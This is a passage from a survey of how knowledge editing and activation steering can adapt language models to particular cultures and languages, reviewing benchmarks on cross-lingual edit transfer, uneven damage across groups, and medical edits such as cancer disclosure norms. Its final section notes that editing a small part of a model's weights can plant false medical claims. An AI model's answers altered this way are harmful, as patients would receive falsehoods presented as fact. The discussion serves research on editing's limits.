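Giving answers in proportion to how common they are is a poor way to advise anybody, even though it sounds fair. Suppose the five regions have equal populations and Central India splits evenly between its two gifts. A proportional model would answer "clothes" 40% of the time, "jewellery" 30%, "bangles" 20% and "sweets" 10%. The average match would be .34, slightly below that of the unedited model. A person who asks once gets only one answer, so no single user experiences the spread of answers across all users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) identifies this as the underlying problem.

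Matching the overall proportions can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. They conclude that a developer must decide whose judgements count and how the model should handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Proportional answers are more useful for research, such as testing a survey before giving it to people.

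An answer fitted to a person's culture is the most helpful kind when it works, but it can also stereotype. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming a culture in the prompt brought out local knowledge that models otherwise didn't use, but also made their answers more stereotyped. People with ties to two cultures may not fit the description of either.

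For questions about customs, giving a range of answers is probably safest when the region is unknown. An engineer could even edit the model to give such an answer: "It depends on the region: often jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, and clothes in the East and West." This includes each region's custom and lets the user pick out the relevant one. But the answer is longer, and someone has to decide how finely to divide the regions. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting many views can overload users and make weak views look as credible as strong ones.

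*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three kinds of pluralism say too little about how societies organise values. Instead of listing viewpoints, it would describe what people expect of one another in particular roles. This is a fair criticism of the gift answer, since a family might expect gold from a grandmother and only sweets from a neighbour. A list of regions omits such differences, though it is still better than giving "jewellery" as the answer for everyone.

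### Harmful customs and relativism

If the right gift depends on where people live, a reader may worry that the right way to treat children does too. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites UNICEF's estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month. Roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries most do.

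The worry fails to separate what people do from what they ought to do. The gift question is about a custom, so what people usually do settles it. A parent who asks whether to hit a child wants advice. A model can truthfully report that many parents in a country hit their children and still advise against it, because a practice can be common without being good for the child.

Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by letting developers exclude answers for reasons such as safety. Without such a limit, their definition would count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population agreed with it. Kazeev and Phan think the limits should come first. They want AI systems to aim for competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and to adapt to culture only once those requirements are met. Questions about gifts would leave plenty of room for such adaptation. They favour filling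 in missing context from local clues or, better, asking the user.

They also respond to the objection that this floor is itself a Western product. They admit that it comes from a tradition, but argue that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably.

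The reply is reasonable, but Kazeev and Phan's floor does less to rule out advice on hitting children than they suggest. They count over 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment at home is lawful. Accuracy requires a model to state the evidence of harm, but not to advise against hitting. Competence depends on which outcome matters, and they let the user's goal decide that, so the floor could still allow advice on hitting for a parent who wants only immediate obedience. To rule out such advice, a developer also needs the moral premise that the child's welfare counts. Someone can hold that premise for every country and still think bangles are the right gift in Chennai.

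An engineer who edits an answer about a custom therefore has to consider how the edit will affect requests for advice. "Most parents here smack their children" might accurately answer a question about what parents do. But if the edit carries over to similar questions, as engineers usually want, the model may give much the same answer to a father who asks what he should do.

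## Whether an edit can be confined to one culture

A conditional edit is meant to change a model's answers only for a particular culture, place or jurisdiction. If such an edit worked, an engineer could make "bangles" the model's answer to a question about gifts for new parents in South India without changing its answer for Delhi.

To confine an edit to one culture, the system has to recognise which questions concern that culture and change only its answers to those. An edit can apply too widely, so that a guest in Delhi gets advice meant for Chennai. It can also apply too narrowly, so that a guest in Chennai gets the new advice when asking about "a gift for new parents" but the old advice when asking what to bring to a naming ceremony.

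### One picture, three reference answers

*CrossCult-KIBench* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an edit can be confined to one culture, using models that take pictures as well as text. One picture shows somebody standing in the middle of an escalator, and the model is asked whether other people would mind. The unedited model replies in Chinese that they would, because people normally keep to one side. The reference answer for China is that it is usually fine, since the emphasis is now on standing firmly for safety.

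The benchmark has 49 scenarios of this kind, drawn from topics in the World Values Survey, with 200 cases each, or 9,800 in all. Every case has a question in English, Chinese and Arabic and a separate answer for the United States, China and the Arab region. The researchers insert the Chinese or Arabic answer for one picture and then ask the model:

- the same question again;
- a question about another picture from the same scenario;
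- the question about the same picture in one of the other languages;
- a question in the same language about a different scenario.

For the last two, the model should answer as it did before the edit. The scores below are for InternVL3.5-8B, an open model. They measure how much its wording overlaps with the reference answer or, in the last two columns, with its old answer. A score of 100 means identical text.

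| Method | Inserted answer | New case, same scenario | Same picture, another group's language | Different scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.24 | 12.23 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.12 | 24.66 | 5.36 | 4.96 |
| MEND (weight edit) | 19.24 | 19.33 | 67.16 | 42.59 |
| IKE (edit placed in the prompt) | 70.25 | 23.58 | 24.92 | 34.46 |
| SERAC (memory-based) | 57.69 | 22.56 | 78.81 | 26.51 |
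| MSCKE (memory-based) | 69.93 | 23.55 | 100 | 91.55 |
| MCKI (memory-based) | 79.83 | 22.20 | 100 | 89.66 |

Fine-tuning made the model learn the inserted answer almost word for word but ruined nearly all its related answers. Much of that damage probably has little to do with culture. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, also rated the answers for meaning from 0 to 10. It gave the fine-tuned model 0.90 on different scenarios, a score for answers that are empty, irrelevant or the opposite of the reference. For example, the fine-tuned model answered the escalator question by repeating a single Chinese character. So the 5.36 shows that other groups' answers changed, but it doesn't show that the model started giving Chinese judgements for Americans.

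MCKI, the method the paper proposes, stores the picture, question and answer with a vector, a list of numbers that summarises them. It computes a vector for each new request and finds the most similar stored entry. If the similarity reaches a threshold, MCKI adds that entry to the prompt. Otherwise the original model answers as usual, which explains the score of 100.

No method did well on new cases from the same scenario. MCKI's overlap score of 22.20 slightly overstates the failure, because a correct answer in different words scores poorly on overlap. But GPT-5.4-mini's ratings rose only from 4.03 to 5.71 out of 10, so a stored answer about one escalator picture helped only modestly with the next.

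The results also depend heavily on the model. SERAC scored 5.75 for preserving other groups' answers on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 78.81 on InternVL. On Qwen3.5-9B, MCKI still scored 100 for preservation, but only 50.66 for the inserted answer.

### What the perfect scores measure

The questions in CrossCult-KIBench never name a culture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafted them and was told to keep the meaning the same in all three languages and not to mention different cultures. The language of the question is therefore the only clue to which culture's answer the model should give. A score of 100 means that MCKI can tell a Chinese question from an English or Arabic one, which is much easier than telling a user in Manila from one in Ohio when both write in English.

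Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a language doesn't define a culture. This is a clear problem when they treat the Arab region as one group, because Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire quite differently in the Global Study of Everyday Norms.

Gemini also drafted the reference answers from the pictures and from notes on each scenario that the researchers had written and checked. The paper describes screening the pictures by hand, but no review of the answers by people in the three regions. One Arabic answer is that most people find a certain hand gesture strange and unfamiliar, and apparently no one from an Arab country checked it. The lack of review matters little for comparing the methods, since any inserted answer would work, but it matters a good deal to a developer who wants to use the benchmark's answers as a guide to what Arabs think.

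### Three answers in one model

In a harder version of the test, the researchers inserted the American, Chinese and Arab answers for the same picture one after another, then checked whether the model still gave all three.

| Method, on InternVL3.5-8B | All three inserted answers | New cases, same scenario | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.55 | 13.53 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.80 | 1.85 | 0.26 |
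| MEND | 2.42 | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| IKE | 75.44 | 27.44 | 28.87 |
| MSCKE | 66.08 | 23.48 | 56.28 |
| MCKI | 85.57 | 28.61 | 83.44 |

After just three edits, the fine-tuned model was further from the reference answers than before editing. Later insertions erased earlier ones, even when the edits began with Arabic and ended with English. The methods with an external memory kept the answers separate much better. On Qwen3.5-9B, MCKI and MSCKE both scored about 60 for the three inserted answers, while fine-tuning scored 2.37.

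On this evidence, an engineer who wants several groups' answers to coexist should store them outside the model's weights. But fine-tuning and MEND are both rather imprecise, and Zeng and colleagues did not test MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which are designed to better preserve a model's existing behavior.

### Edits that stay in one language

MEMIT's edits can be confined to one language even when nobody intends it. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,010 items in Chinese, with Chinese literature as the largest topic, and produce an English version of each. Reviewers corrected both versions. Each item pairs a true answer with a false one, which is the target of the edit. The researchers then made 1,000 edits to Llama3-8B in Chinese, in English or in both languages.

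| Method and language of the edits | Reliability in Chinese (%) | Reliability in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
| MEMIT, English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| MEMIT, both | 63.21 | 72.73 |
| PMET, Chinese | 41.83 | 19.50 |
| PMET, English | 43.15 | 19.60 |

The English edits in the second row probably did not carry over into Chinese, although the Chinese score is fairly high. Hu and colleagues give no scores for the unedited model, but PMET, another weight-editing method, scored about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 19.5% in English whichever language the edits were in. Those are presumably the model's scores without a successful edit. The measure counts matching word fragments, so even a wrong answer can get partial credit. If those scores are the baseline, the Chinese edits gained about 20 points in Chinese and nothing in English.

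When the researchers edited in both languages, each set of edits worked about as well as it had alone. They also illustrate an edit with different targets in Chinese and English, after which the model gives the corresponding answer in each language. A developer whose users divide neatly by language could use this as a kind of conditional edit, without a router or external memory.

To explain the separation, Hu and colleagues compared the changes that MEMIT made to the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the Chinese and English edits, it was between 0.027 and 0.042. The change from editing in both languages was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The analysis covers one layer of one model. Two unrelated changes to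 a matrix with tens of millions of numbers would also be nearly perpendicular, so the result shows that the edits have little in common, but not that the model keeps its Chinese and English knowledge in separate places.

### Why an English edit misses Hindi

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out where the effect is lost. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in four other languages. When they used AlphaEdit to insert a standard set of false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but in only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

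Their analysis uses the keys and values from the MEMIT formula. Suppose an edit to a fact in English makes the change r₁ to the value for the English subject. An edit made directly in Hindi would have made the change r₂ at the Hindi subject's key. A share α of the English change also appears at the Hindi key, so the shortfall is

g = r₂ − α r₁.

Part of r₂ points in the same direction as r₁, and the rest is perpendicular to it: r₂ = γ r₁ + r₂⊥. The relative size of the shortfall is then

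‖g‖² ÷ ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² ÷ ‖r₁‖².

With the ROME method, the averages for Hindi at layer 20 are α = 0.025, γ = 0.231 and ‖r₂⊥‖ ÷ ‖r₁‖ = 0.901. The first term is about 0.04 and the second is 0.81. So hardly any of the English change appears at the Hindi key, and even if more of it did, it would mostly point in the wrong direction. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact lowered the perpendicular part only to between 0.77 and 0.80 across the languages. The English change explained less than 4% of the variation in the change required in the other language.

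However, the perpendicular part can't be the whole explanation. It is 0.913 for German, slightly larger than for Hindi, yet English edits carry over to German far better. In these figures, the two languages differ mainly in α, which is 0.212 for German. When Verma and colleagues compared individual facts, the size of the shortfall correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how badly the edit transferred.

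In the same study, training the model to represent the same fact more similarly in different languages raised α for Urdu from 0.015 to 0.517 and the success rate of English edits in Urdu from 46.7% to 59.2%. The success rate rose six points in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi and fell eleven points in German. The model's accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test fell by 4 to 8 points in every language. Both models in the study are small and all the facts are short, so these figures may not hold for a larger model or longer answers about customs.

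### Spilling over and failing to cross

CrossCult-KIBench and CLM-Bench seem to contradict each other. In CrossCult-KIBench, edits made in Chinese or Arabic disrupted answers in other languages, while in CLM-Bench, Chinese edits had no apparent effect on the English versions of the same facts.

But the two benchmarks count different things. Zeng and colleagues lower the score whenever an answer in another language changes at all. Hu and colleagues raise the English score only when the answer moves towards the target. An edit can disrupt an English answer without replacing it with the Chinese one, and a model that repeats one character has done exactly that. The methods differ too. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama3-8B scored 92.09% for keeping its old answers to unrelated English questions. (Those questions had nothing to do with the edited facts, so this is an easier test than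 asking about the same picture.)

It is a fault if a correction that everyone needs does not carry over to other languages. Verma and colleagues warn that a safety fix made in English may not protect people who write in another language. If the edit concerns a custom, the same failure could protect people who never wanted it, but it would not protect those who write in the language of the edit, whatever their culture.

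Suppose the engineer in Manila writes the rice edit in English. A user in Ohio who asks in English gets "rice", as could English speakers anywhere else. A user in Tbilisi who asks in Georgian may well still get "bread", though neither study tested Georgian. A user in Manila who asks in Tagalog might not get "rice" either, even though the engineer made the edit for users like this one. Verma and colleagues cite evidence that edits transfer more easily between languages that share a script, so the odds are better for Tagalog than for Hindi.

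### Uneven damage within English

Within a single language, editing a fact about one person can change a model's answers about others, and the damage is greater for some groups than for others. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this using SEESAW-CF, a set of 3,516 English-language edits to facts about people. One test changes a Dutch mathematician's native language from Dutch to English, then checks whether the model still rates English as more likely than Dutch to be Barack Obama's native language. The dataset labels each person by race, gender and geographic origin, so the researchers could see for which groups the model's confidence in the facts fell.

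Halevy and colleagues conclude that edited models became less confident especially about Asian and African subjects. In the clearest case, which used MEND, changing one person's citizenship to an African or Asian country made the model less sure of the citizenship of Black and East Asian people who really were citizens of those countries. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had seen more text about North America and so started with firmer knowledge.

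There is good evidence that the damage from editing is uneven across groups, but which groups suffer most depends on the method and on the fact being edited. Fine-tuning did the most damage overall in edits to native language and birthplace, and the damage was especially severe for people from North America and Europe. After MEMIT edits to five models, people from the Middle East, East Asia and Western Europe were affected most.

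Edits also altered other facts about the same person. GPT-J named a person's field of work correctly 24% of the time before an edit to their gender, 7% after a MEMIT edit and 2% after a MEND edit. Three annotators in the United States compared 252 pairs of longer texts from before and after MEMIT edits. They found more sexism after edits to gender and more xenophobia after edits to citizenship. Most citizenship edits changed a European's citizenship to that of an Asian, Middle Eastern or African country, so they may have brought out prejudices about those places that were already in the model.

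These models are old, and a person's birthplace isn't a custom, but the method would suit customs well. Even if the overall locality score is 95%, one group's answers could account for most of the missing 5%.

### Learning the name and little else

A model that has learned one answer about a culture may still be unable to connect it with any other information it has about that culture. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, using CulturalBind, a collection of about 3,200 pictures of 1,090 cultural concepts from 14 regions, including dishes, instruments and festivals. They picked concepts that a model failed to recognise, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, and edited the model to name them.

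Single edits nearly always worked, with reliability between 84% and 100% across eight methods and three models. Portability was only between 7% and 28%. It was measured with two kinds of questions: some about the concept's appearance, without a picture, and others about background knowledge, with the picture shown, such as where people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings.

In a sample of these follow-up answers, 77% to 88% were the same as before the edit, and new errors were about as common as corrections. The low scores therefore reflect what the models already couldn't do, and the edits barely helped. A model can learn to say "nadaswaram" without linking the picture to the place and occasion where the instrument belongs, and an edit that should apply only in a certain place relies on such links.

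Performance also fell as edits accumulated. It had dropped sharply by the 50th edit, and after 250 edits, two of the fine-tuning methods had collapsed on both Qwen models. With one of these methods, the smaller Qwen model still recognised 54.4% of the concepts from the last quarter of the edits but only 19.2% of those from the first quarter. WISE, which keeps edits in a second copy of some weights and selects which copy to use, reduced forgetting but performed poorly on both old and new edits.

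Adapting a model to a country could easily take more than 250 edits. In the INDICA study of five Indian regions, people within each region agreed on an answer to 80 questions, but the answers differed between regions. Writing in each region's answers would take 400 edits. CulturalBind covers only English and concerns recognising things, not judging behaviour, so its results don't show how quickly edits about manners would decay.

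### Looking for a culture inside the model

A conditional edit would be easier to build if models had an internal switch for each culture that an engineer could attach the new answer to. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons that help answer questions about culture, and found that fewer than 1% do. Disabling these neurons in Qwen3-14B lowered its accuracy on everyday knowledge from 16 countries from 66% to 36% (guessing would give 25%). Its scores on two general language tests barely changed.

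The researchers also looked for neurons tied to single countries, but the results were less clear. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, but answers about Spain usually got worse too. The top neuron for Iran was also active in questions about Azerbaijan, and it helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran. The researchers infer that such neurons hold pieces of knowledge and do not signal which culture a question is about. Editing Mexico's neurons would therefore risk changing answers about Spain, and the edit would have no general signal for Mexico to rely on.

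Yamamoto and colleagues propose using their map to decide where to make cultural edits, but they haven't tried it. The culture neurons they mapped are mostly in the early and middle MLP layers, much the same part of the network that MEMIT changes. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on unrelated language tasks, it lost cultural knowledge if they updated the parts with the most culture neurons, but hardly any if they updated parts with none. MEMIT edits on unrelated subjects might do similar damage, though the experiment didn't include any.

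### Steering at the time of the answer

Steering does not permanently change the model. While the model generates an answer, the system adds a vector to its hidden states to push them in a chosen direction, and it can use a different vector, or none, for the next user. Steering can therefore be applied for one culture and not others, as long as the developer knows which culture the user has in mind.

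In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for 22 countries using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into features that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. When a writing prompt named no country, 33.1% of responses were closest to the pattern for the United States and 26.9% to that for the United Kingdom. AI judges compared steered text from Gemma-2-9B with text from a prompt that simply named the country. They considered the steered text more faithful to the intended culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. Steering also helped when the prompt did name the country.

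This suggests that models often contain more knowledge about a culture than a plain prompt brings out, so some gaps may not need an edit. But neighbouring countries share features here too. Several Mediterranean countries share one for olives and olive oil, so pushing a model towards Greece presumably also pushes it somewhat towards Greece's neighbours.

Values are harder to separate than foods. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. They gave each model dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. The steering vector is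 the average difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of option.

Moving a model along one scale always moved it along the other. The entanglement ratio divides the unintended movement by the intended one, so 0 would be perfect control. The ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Making Llama one point more secular would also move it about 0.7 points along the other scale. Adding a detailed national profile to the prompt lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two. In workplace dilemmas, the ratio stayed at 0.80 or above for all three.

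The models may have learned part of this from people, since countries that score high on one scale tend to score high on the other. Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 in the survey data, but this means that one scale accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between countries on the other. If a developer steered a model to match the religious views of a country whose people are secular but not especially concerned with self-expression, the model's answers about self-expression would become less like theirs.

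## Edits that touch healthcare

Bad advice about cancer can shorten a patient's life by months or spoil the months they have left, while bad advice about a gift may embarrass a guest. Medical advice also mixes claims that hold for every patient with recommendations that depend on the patient's country, family and own wishes. An editing algorithm treats both as a question with a target answer, so the engineer has to know which kind an edit will change.

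### Facts, guidelines and norms of care

| What the edit changes | Example | Can one answer be right for every patient? |
|---|---|---|
| A biomedical fact | Which of two drug combinations keeps a cancer away for longer | Usually, if the evidence covers patients like them |
| A guideline | The age at which to start breast cancer screening | Only if the answer says which country it applies to |
| A norm about care | Whether to tell a patient that a cancer is incurable | No, because patients want different things |

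Biomedical facts are the safest to edit, but they aren't free of cultural assumptions. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of cancer trial results for testing edits, and they acknowledge that the trials over-represent Western populations. A result may be less certain for groups of patients that few trials have included.

Whether one treatment is "superior" also depends on which outcome matters most. When a study reported several outcomes, Thede and colleagues kept one, giving priority to how long patients lived and how long they went without the disease getting worse. They admit that this ranking involves value judgements, and patients don't all share those values. The systematic review *What are the palliative and end-of-life care needs and preferences of people* includes an American study of 4,214 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, in which 80%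 of Black patients would have spent all their personal resources to extend their lives, compared with 72% of Asian, 69.1% of Hispanic and 54.1% of White patients. An edit that turns "A extends survival more than B" into "A is better" decides for the patient that survival matters most.

Medical guidelines differ between countries, even when they are based on the same trials, because countries weigh false alarms and costs differently. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women start regular mammograms at 40, while the NHS in England has long first invited women at around 50. If an engineer writes "40" into a model's weights, the model will give women in England advice that their health service doesn't follow. A conditional edit could work, but the model would have to know the user's country.

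Norms about care include who hears a diagnosis, who consents to treatment and how a family looks after a new mother. Many Chinese families, for instance, expect a woman to avoid cold food for about a month after giving birth. If she asks a model whether she can eat fruit from the fridge, she may want to know whether it will harm her or how to deal with a mother-in-law who disapproves. An edit that makes the model answer "yes" ignores the family, while one that makes it answer "no" presents a custom as a medical fact.

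### Whether to tell a patient that a cancer is incurable

The clearest figures on this norm are more than thirty years old. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County. The interviewers shared the ethnic background of the people they interviewed, and every Korean American and Mexican American respondent chose to answer in their native language. The questions were about a patient whose cancer had spread and whose doctor believed it was incurable.

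| Share who agreed (%) | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47 | 65 | 88 | 87 |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 35 | 48 | 63 | 69 |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 28 | 41 | 60 | 65 |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed only about whether the patient should be told too. On life support, 57% of Korean Americans and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide.

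Opinions also varied within the groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers wanted the patient to hear the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those aged 81 or over wanted this, compared with 52% of younger people. Among European Americans, 81% of Protestants and 61% of the others thought a doctor should tell a patient that death was likely.

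American doctors have also changed their minds about whether to tell patients they have cancer. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% did not tell them. By 1979, 97% made it their policy to do so. A model edited to match American medical practice in 1961 would have needed the opposite edit by 1979.

The Los Angeles sample was not random and included nobody under 65, so the percentages probably don't describe people in their forties today. More recent reviews still report strong disagreement over disclosure. *Cultural Differences in Patients’ Preferences for Paternalism*, which compares Mexican and American patients, describes a sixty-year-old Japanese American woman with leukaemia whose family insisted on keeping the diagnosis from her. Her American doctors told her anyway so that she could make her own decisions. The paper also cites interviews in which Indian, Filipino,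 Chinese and Italian families called the Western habit of telling people directly "too abrupt" and "terrifying".

A family's silence doesn't always reflect what the patient wants. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a young Latino immigrant woman with terminal cancer whose male relatives dominated the decisions and limited what doctors could say to her directly. Patients sometimes try to protect their families, too. In a study of 24 Latina women with metastatic cancer, also in the systematic review, patients worried about burdening relatives with how ill they were. A single case and a small study can't show how common either pattern is, but a rule such as "Latino families prefer not to tell" would fail both kinds of patient.

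### What a fixed answer would do

Suppose a daughter asks a hospital's AI assistant whether the doctor should tell her father that his cancer is incurable, and the engineer has to choose a target answer. We can use the Los Angeles figures to estimate roughly how many people each answer would suit, if we assume that the assistant serves equal numbers from the four groups and that an answer suits a person when it matches what they said was right.

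| Question | One answer for everybody | Each group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about the cancer? | 72% ("yes") | 73% |
| Tell the patient that they will probably die? | 54% ("yes") | 62% |
| Who decides about life support? | 49% ("the patient") | 57% |

Adapting the diagnosis answer to the user's ethnicity gains hardly anything. If the assistant says "yes" to everyone, it contradicts 53% of the Korean Americans. If a conditional edit changes their answer to "no", it contradicts the other 47%. On life support, even the adapted answers conflict with the views of 43% of people. (Respondents were judging what should happen to a patient in general, so their wishes for themselves might differ.)

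An engineer might be tempted to base this sort of edit on a clinicians' guide. Stanford Geriatrics' *Delivery of Care* states that Koreans often believe only the family should be told about a terminal diagnosis. The word "often" is fair, given the survey, but a target answer of "tell the family" would omit that qualification.

The edit might also affect people it was never meant for. If "tell the family first" carries over to similar questions, a patient who pastes in a scan report and asks what it means could get an evasive reply. After an edit towards "always tell the patient", a daughter whose father has already said he would rather not hear could get a lecture. A doctor can't take the news back once a patient has heard it. Withheld news can still be shared later, but a patient who hears it too late may lose the chance to choose a treatment or say goodbye.

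Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions themselves, or have their family do so. This is a much better target for an edit than "yes" or "no", because a Korean American who wants to know and one who doesn't can both get what they want. But the question itself may frighten a patient, since Stanford Geriatrics notes that some Koreans believe talking about death can bring it on. A doctor can reduce that risk by asking before the test results arrive, and can ask in private so that relatives don't influence the answer.

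The recommendation also rests on a moral premise that the patient should decide whether the family decides. Someone who thinks this authority belongs to the family from the start could object that the engineer has still written in patient autonomy. Blackhall and colleagues openly accept the premise. They see a patient's choice to rely on the family as a broader form of autonomy, and they argue that forcing information on someone who doesn't want it may be another form of "doctor knows best".

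### Medical edits that stop at the edited question

Even with a well-chosen target, an edit helps patients only if the model uses the new answer when it gives advice. *Beyond Memorization* tested this with a benchmark called MedEditBench. The researchers edited a model to correct its wrong answers to exam questions. They then tested it on the same questions with the options reordered, new clinical scenarios based on the same facts, and unrelated questions it had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

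| Method | Edited question (%) | New scenario (%) | Earlier correct answers kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| MEMIT (weight edit) | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| AlphaEdit (weight edit) | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| GRACE (memory-based) | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 |

The exam questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. A model edited with MEMIT scored barely higher, even on the questions it had been edited to answer.

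Inserting an explanation instead of the bare answer raised average performance by 6.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The model itself had written the explanation from a textbook passage. This is useful for facts but would be riskier for a norm. An explanation of why a doctor should tell the patient would probably mention a right to know, and the model might then apply that reason to decisions about consent or life support.

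Repeated edits caused more damage. After 100 MEMIT edits, the two Llama models scored zero on a mathematics test and a factual quiz, and their output included random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved these general skills well, but 100 medical edits still lowered accuracy on a separate set of medical questions by 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 28.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

MedKIT is closer to the way medical knowledge really changes. Its 6,196 updates come from HemOnc.org, a reference site for cancer specialists, and cover studies published between 1960 and 2026. Each one states whether a treatment is superior, inferior or no different to another for a given condition, setting and outcome. Thede and colleagues applied the 283 updates from 2025 onwards to five models in 48 weekly batches, using twelve methods. They then checked whether each model could:

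- answer the edited question;
- answer a reworded version;
- answer correctly with the two treatments swapped;
- compare the treatments in its own words;
- recommend a treatment consistent with the new result, without any prompt to compare the two.

The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Open comparison | Recommendation |
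|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (weight edit) | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| GRACE (memory-based) | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MEMOIR (memory-based) | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| SEEKR (further training) | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Correct study abstract in the prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 |

An edited model could usually repeat the trial result when asked the exact question, but it still recommended the same treatments as before. GRACE failed whenever the question was reworded. AlphaEdit, the steadiest method in MedEditBench, made most of the models worse even on the questions targeted by the edits. The longer series of updates may be part of the reason.

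GPT-4o scored the last two columns, and its scores correlated more closely with those of two clinicians on comparisons (0.83) than on recommendations (0.64). The weaker correlation makes small differences in the last column unreliable, but it hardly explains the 40-point gap between editing the model and putting the right abstract in the prompt.

The abstracts worked because the researchers supplied the correct ones. When the system searched for them with a standard keyword method, the right study was among the top three results only about 40% of the time, and the recommendations did not improve. The results in the bottom row still support putting medical evidence in the prompt, where a developer can also match the screening guideline to the patient's country, such as England or the United States.

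*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for models that interpret medical images. Three medical experts reviewed all 6,987 of its questions about scans and other pictures. In 17 of the 18 combinations of six editing methods and three general-purpose models, the edited model gave the target answer more than 97% of the time, and rewording the question made little difference. But portability was only 20% to 62% on these models, and it never exceeded 43% on three models trained for medicine. As in the tests on pictures of dishes and instruments, the models learned a new label but often couldn't reason with it.

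### The missing second country

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a medical edit suits patients in more than one country or culture. MedKIT's recommendation prompt gives the condition and setting but no country, though the treatment must be "consistent with current clinical guidelines". A model that followed Japanese guidelines could lose marks for doing so, and the score would not show the reason.

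Thede and colleagues also excluded 154 updates from their main experiments because studies had reached different results for the same comparison. They kept these updates in the released data. Excluding them is sensible if the aim is to compare editing methods on clear cases, but it means the results don't show what an edit does when two respectable answers exist.

One of MedEditBench's two question sets uses Indian exam answers as the standard for every user. This is harmless for many questions, such as which stain reveals a particular disease of the cornea, because the answer is the same in Delhi and Chicago. It would matter if a question were about a first-choice drug or consent from a relative, where the answer can differ between countries. Even the factual answers need checking. The researchers excluded speech and language pathology because its answers often contradicted the explanations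 given with them.

MedMKEB's questions are about what an image shows, so they rarely involve norms about care. An editing method could score well on all three benchmarks even if its edits led a model to advise every family in Los Angeles to keep a diagnosis secret.

### False claims put in on purpose

An edit can also plant a false medical claim. Like many editing benchmarks, MedMKEB uses false target answers. Xu and colleagues replaced each correct answer with the most similar incorrect option. Their results show that changing a small part of a model's weights can make it repeat a medical falsehood.

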